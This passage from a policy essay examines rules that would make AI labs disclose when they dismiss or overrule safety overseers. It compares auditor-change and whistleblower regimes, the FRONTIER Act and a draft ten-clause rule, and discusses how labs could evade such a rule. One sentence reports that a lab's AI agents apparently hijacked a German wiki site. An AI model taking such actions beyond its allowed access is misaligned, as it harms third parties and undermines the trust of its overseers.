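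Privilege generally protects what lawyers and clients tell each other, not the underlying facts. A lab could therefore report when it dismissed an overseer and what objection the overseer had recorded, without disclosing any legal advice. Readers would still have to guess at the lab's motive. Labs might also start involving lawyers in ordinary safety disputes to try to keep those disputes private.

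### Candour in internal debate

People who work on safety need to be able to raise half-formed concerns without worrying about how they will look in public. If every written objection could lead to a report, a researcher might keep a doubt to themselves to avoid embarrassing colleagues. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that pressure to publish could discourage labs from examining their own practices too closely, in case they found something they would have to disclose.

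The claim that disclosure damages candour is mostly a prediction, like the lawyers' warning in 2003. British civil servants' reluctance to request ministerial directions supports it only weakly, because publication may not be the cause of that reluctance. Secrecy can also damage candour, as Wang's warning to colleagues after the October 2026 dismissals suggests.

One protection is to report only formal objections to a final decision and keep the earlier discussion private. The auditor-change rule similarly leaves out early differences that are soon resolved. But this requires someone to object formally, and managers may pressure them not to.

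Confidential reports would reduce the embarrassment, and Charnock and colleagues expect labs to be more open with reviewers who promise confidentiality. But a lab may fear its regulator as much as the public. The New York lawyers opposed even a private notice to the SEC because they thought it would make clients wary.

Lawmakers could also give overseers a right to see test results and attend release meetings, so that a lab could not respond to the rule by shutting them out. Lawyers had no such right under the SEC's proposal, which made their warning that they would be shut out more credible. Even if overseers could attend, executives could settle the matter among themselves before the meeting.

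## What a rule for AI labs would have to specify

Lawmakers drafting a disclosure rule for AI labs could borrow from at least six existing rules, which differ on almost every point that matters.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Right of reply | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US auditor-change rule | Auditor is dismissed, resigns or declines to stand again | Disagreements, serious warnings and recent modified opinions, but no reason | Public | Four business days | Published letter | SEC enforcement, often only a request to correct the filing |
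| US rule on directors | Director leaves over a disagreement or is removed for cause | The disagreement | Public | Four business days | Published letter | SEC enforcement; Hewlett-Packard paid no fine |
| Basel principles on bank risk officers | Removal | The removal and the reasons | Public for the removal, supervisor for the reasons | None | None | None, unless national law adds one |
| US law on inspectors general | Removal or transfer | Detailed, case-specific reasons | Congress | 30 days beforehand | None | None that a court has yet applied |
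| UK ministerial directions | Minister overrules a department's top official | The objection and the order | Public, or two committee chairs if confidential | Order before the spending; no fixed date for publication | The official's own letter | Political only |
| Form U5 for US brokers | Broker's registration ends | The reason, unless the broker left voluntarily or died | Regulators, and partly the public | 30 days | Broker gets a copy and can seek a correction | Defamation damages in most states |

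Only the British procedure covers overruling. It depends on an official who wants the order in writing and a department that normally won't spend the money without that written order, and most labs have neither. The penalties in all the procedures are weak, so a rule for labs would need its own penalty.

### Where the auditor analogy holds and where it fails

A company can often replace the auditors and safety overseers who check it, which is a basic weakness of both. Outsiders rely on their work and usually can't repeat it.

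The analogy between auditors and safety leads is weaker when it comes to what they produce. The auditor-change rule can cover disputes that an auditor would have mentioned in the audit report. A safety lead may advise in a meeting, comment on a draft, or run tests that somebody else interprets, so there may be no document in which an unresolved dispute would have appeared.

Auditors and companies also argue from a shared set of accounting principles, whereas labs mostly set their own limits. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Two competent people could therefore read the same test results and policy and disagree about whether the lab may release the model. An outsider would have no agreed standard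 for deciding between them.

A listed company that loses its auditor must find a new one, who will examine the same books and can ask the previous auditor about past disputes, but a lab can leave a safety post empty or divide the work among several teams. An audit firm also has other clients and its own lawyers, while a safety lead usually has one employer and may own shares that depend on staying there.

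Some overseers are closer to auditors than others. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees are outsiders. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create overseers that resemble auditors much more closely. The bill, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier to assess whether their safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace* (Canary Institute, 2026) estimates that this second duty would cover about five companies. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

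Labs would choose and pay both the auditor and the verifier. The bill would forbid labs to make an auditor's pay depend on its findings, but its sections on auditing and verification don't require a lab to announce that it has replaced either firm. This would leave AI labs roughly where listed companies were before the SEC began regulating auditor changes. Shopping for a lenient verifier would be somewhat harder than shopping for a lenient auditor, because the verifier must send each report to the government and the lab at the same time. But a lab could dismiss a verifier between reports, before the verifier had reported its latest concerns. Congress could fix this by copying much of the SEC's auditor-change rule into the bill, since these overseers would also be outside firms that report regularly.

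### What others have proposed

No known published proposal would require AI labs to disclose both the removal and the overruling of safety overseers, though several come close.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025) that companies report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and describe in their annual reports how they govern AI. They based the proposal on a 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule. They collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from the previous three years and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. Reportable incidents would include systematic model failures and major outages, but not internal disputes about safety. The proposal would cover only companies that report to the SEC, so they also wanted Congress to reverse changes made in 2012 that help large companies stay private.

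*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give a lab four business days, a deadline borrowed from the SEC, to tell the government about a material change in how far AI systems were automating its research. The lab would also report every quarter, including on how much of that work people still reviewed. Most of these filings would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Each lab would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, as Anthropic has also suggested in its proposal for a transparency law. Naming an officer helps a little, because outsiders can notice when the name changes. But the blueprint would not require a lab to report that it had dismissed the officer or rejected the officer's advice.

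The FRONTIER Act probably comes closest to exposing a removal. Its annual audit would have to assess the lab's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. An auditor could report that a lab had sidelined its head of safety, and the lab would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. However, the audit could come many months after the removal. Fan and Nguyen would require a board-level safety committee. A disclosure rule could also cover that committee, but requiring one would not itself create a duty to disclose.

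The published objections mostly concern ideas related to mandatory disclosure, not disclosure itself. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knew of no law protecting staff who share information with outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. His view arguably supports a reporting rule, since a researcher whose objection already reaches a regulator has less reason to leak it.

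The Canary Institute's criticisms of the FRONTIER Act are more directly relevant to drafting such a rule. Under the bill, a safety incident report must include only the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model, unless later regulations add more. The official who receives these reports would have no power to demand documents. The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. Under the same conditions, a report about a dismissed overseer would be of little use, because the lab could write almost anything and the one person able to contradict it would take a large risk by doing so.

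The FRONTIER Act would also affect who could adopt a rule. New York could plausibly adopt one by regulation under its RAISE Act. But the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, external audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A duty to report overruled safety objections would almost certainly count as transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a state might still be able to require companies in every industry to report certain departures.

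### Publishing reasons, reporting them privately or adding no rule

Supporters of publishing the reasons can argue that most of the people who respond to a dispute at a lab are not regulators and need the information quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees and investors had to choose sides with only one sentence of official explanation. Labs have since been slow to volunteer bad news. Nolan reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues more generally that public information about labs helps consumers and policymakers make better decisions, especially if someone independent can verify it.

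The best objection to requiring a published reason is that it may not settle why an overseer was removed. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". The public knew the company's reason and her denial but couldn't tell who was right, and she had to look for work with the accusation in the newspapers. Supporters of disclosure could answer that a rule should require facts the lab can't easily distort, such as whether she had formally objected to the release and when the lab was due to decide on it.

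A confidential report avoids much of the harm of a public one, and its recipient can ask for evidence. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue in the October 2026 dismissals concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, even a fair public explanation might have revealed some of what the company wanted to protect. A regulator could have compared the researchers' messages with the policies then in force without publishing either. A rule could also make it safer for labs to be honest, and ARI proposes that no developer be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone.

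But this approach relies heavily on the regulator. The bank HBOS's supervisor knew about Paul Moore's allegations for years without any visible result. The Canary Institute notes that the FRONTIER Act would give its new office no money and staff it with an official whom the Commerce Secretary could dismiss at will. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks until the government dissolved it in January 2025, partway through an inquiry. If labs report everything in private, a regulator can ignore the reports without anyone knowing. Publishing the bare fact of each removal would at least let outsiders ask the regulator what it had done.

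Opponents of a new rule can point out that existing law already covers some of this conduct. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that SB 53 makes the commitments in a lab's published framework legally binding. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas. The October dismissals became public without a disclosure rule, and within days Representative Greg Casar promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. The evidence that the auditor-change rule deters opinion shopping is also weak, so there is no strong reason to expect a similar rule for labs to deter much.

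Opponents' most serious argument is that the rule could backfire. A lab with several independent-minded overseers would have many objections to report, so it would look worse than a lab with no such overseers. Labs could comply most easily by giving fewer people clear oversight responsibilities and asking them for less in writing.

Existing law has gaps that weaken the first of these arguments. A binding framework doesn't protect an overseer the lab has left out of it, and the October dismissals might have received much less attention if two of the researchers hadn't helped investigate the best-known safety incident of the year. The risk of backfiring is harder to answer, because a lab with no overseers would have nothing to disclose. To remove that risk, lawmakers would also have to require certain posts or committees, as Fan and Nguyen propose, which would be a considerably larger intervention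 than a duty to disclose.

### An illustrative rule

The draft rule below is an illustration, and no legislature or organisation has proposed it. It would require a lab to publish a few facts when a safety overseer is removed or overruled, and to send the reasons to a regulator with power to demand documents.

1. A covered lab is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.
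2. A covered overseer is any director of the lab or of an organisation that controls it; any member of a body that can appoint those directors or halt a release; anyone who leads a safety assessment that the lab uses in deciding whether to train, use or release a model; the lab's main contact for an outside evaluator; or a team or committee with any of these duties. Job titles are irrelevant.
3. A recorded objection is an overseer's statement to a decision-maker that the lab should not train, use or release a model, or should do so only on a stated condition. A statement that the overseer can no longer rely on what management says about safety also counts. An oral objection counts if the overseer sends the lab or the regulator a written version within five business days. An objection lapses only if the overseer withdraws it in writing before the decision.
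4. An overruling is a decision to go ahead while a recorded objection to it stands.
5. When an overseer leaves for any reason or loses any of the duties in clause 2, the lab must publish, within four business days, the date, the post, who approved the change, who is taking over, and how many objections the overseer recorded in the past year. It may name staff below the head of a team only with their consent.
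6. By the same deadline, the lab must send the regulator its reasons, the text of the objections and a list of the overseer's unfinished assessments.
7. Before carrying out an overruling, the lab must send the regulator the objection and its answer. It must publish a summary within 30 days, unless the regulator agrees to a delay with a fixed end date.
8. The overseer must receive each report by the day the lab files it and may reply within ten business days. The lab must publish any reply to a public report, except for details that the regulator agrees to withhold. No contract may restrict a reply. A claim for defamation over a report or reply requires proof of malice.
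9. Each year, the lab must publish how many objections its overseers recorded and how many it accepted, how many it overruled and how many the overseers withdrew.
10. The regulator may fine a lab up to $1 million a day for a missing or knowingly false report. A truthful report does not in itself lead to a penalty.

The thresholds in the first clause are close to those ARI suggests. They don't depend on revenue, so they would cover a well-funded lab with few customers. The maximum fine matches the FRONTIER Act's fine for breaches of its transparency and verification duties. The draft covers every departure so that nobody has to decide whether a resignation was voluntary, but this means many reports would be about people who just found another job.

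### The rule applied to four events

If the rule had covered OpenAI in November 2023, Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November would have triggered the first report, because he was a director. OpenAI's models may have used too little computing power to qualify at the time. A deadline of four business days would have been too slow for this dispute. Because of Thanksgiving, the report would have been due on 24 November, after OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

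The second report, on the departures of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, would have been due on 28 November. It would have stated who approved the change and how many objections each of the three had recorded. Clause 3 would have covered Toner's complaint that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it about safety, provided she had put it in writing before she left. Her reply would have been due by 12 December, more than five months before she gave her examples on a podcast. She might not have wanted to reply, but she would have had some protection from a lawsuit. The disclosures probably wouldn't have saved the directors' seats, but they would have given regulators and customers a specific allegation to examine while OpenAI's new board was still setting up its own review.

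Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report its reorganisation of the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 in the first week of August, well over a week before the Financial Times reported it. The draft requires a report whenever an overseer's duties move to someone else, so it would hardly matter whether OpenAI had "disbanded" the team, which was the subject of the public argument. OpenAI would have had to say who was taking over each duty, which it did only after the newspaper story. The regulator would also have received a list of unfinished assessments, and could have asked whether the team had been looking into the Hugging Face break-in. The report would not have shown whether anyone still considered all the risks together, which was the main worry about the change.

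The October 2026 dismissals show that who a rule covers depends on how it defines an overseer. Korbak would be covered as METR's technical contact, and Wang probably would be because she co-led work on safety cases. Balesni tested models' alignment, but it isn't publicly known whether he led an assessment that OpenAI used in its decisions. A lab and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the rule covers someone in his position.

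Those covered would mainly have gained written reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he publicly invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns, according to Huo. OpenAI told Huo that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A regulator with the details could have checked these claims against emails and access records. The public would have learned less, because the researchers had already published their side, but it would have found out who approved the dismissals and whether any of the three had recorded an objection. If none had, this would have counted somewhat in OpenAI's favour.

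OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would not have required a report at the time. As far as is publicly known, nobody lost their post over it, and the company didn't go ahead against an objection. If an overseer had formally objected, the case would have appeared in the annual total of accepted objections a year or so later. That total provides little information, but without it the rule would publicise only the disputes that overseers lose.

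### How a lab could get around the rule

Changing someone's title would do little to help a lab avoid the rule, because the draft defines overseers by what they do. The lab might have more success dividing an assessment among so many people that nobody clearly leads it. The regulator could require a list of who is responsible for each assessment and treat a gap in the list as a breach. But the lab would write the list, and an outsider would need access to the lab's staff to check it.

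A lab could avoid disclosure more effectively by keeping objections oral. The draft lets an overseer write an objection down afterwards, but that takes some courage if managers have made clear they don't want it in writing. A stronger rule would require each overseer to state in writing, before every major release, whether they support it, object to it or have no view, much as British officials must assess the government's largest projects whether or not they object. An overseer who had serious doubts but wrote "no view" would at least have to explain that if something went wrong. However, these statements could quickly become a formality, particularly at a lab that releases models every few weeks.

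Reorganisations are hard to write a rule for because labs have them often, mostly for ordinary reasons. The draft covers any transfer of an overseer's duties, so it would produce many routine reports, and a significant one could go unnoticed among them. It would also miss slow neglect, as when OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, because no single event there would have triggered a report. A rule could require a report whenever a safety team lost, say, a third of its staff or computing power within six months, but a lab could avoid reporting by cutting a quarter and waiting before it cut more.

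A lab could no longer avoid reporting a departure by negotiating an exit, since resignations count too. A settlement couldn't erase an earlier objection either, because an overseer can withdraw one only before the lab makes its decision. But the lab could still pay for silence by offering generous severance on the unwritten understanding that the overseer wouldn't reply. Requiring the lab to give the regulator the terms of any payment would make this riskier, but an overseer might still reasonably prefer a quiet departure and a good reference to a public argument.

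The draft does not adequately address a lab that appoints overseers who are unlikely to object. Such a lab would report few departures and no overrulings, so its record would look excellent. A sharp fall in annual objections after a new appointment might be a clue, but it could equally mean that the models had become safer or that managers were fixing problems earlier. An outside auditor who could interview staff and read test results would be more likely to notice, but under the FRONTIER Act the lab would choose the auditor too.
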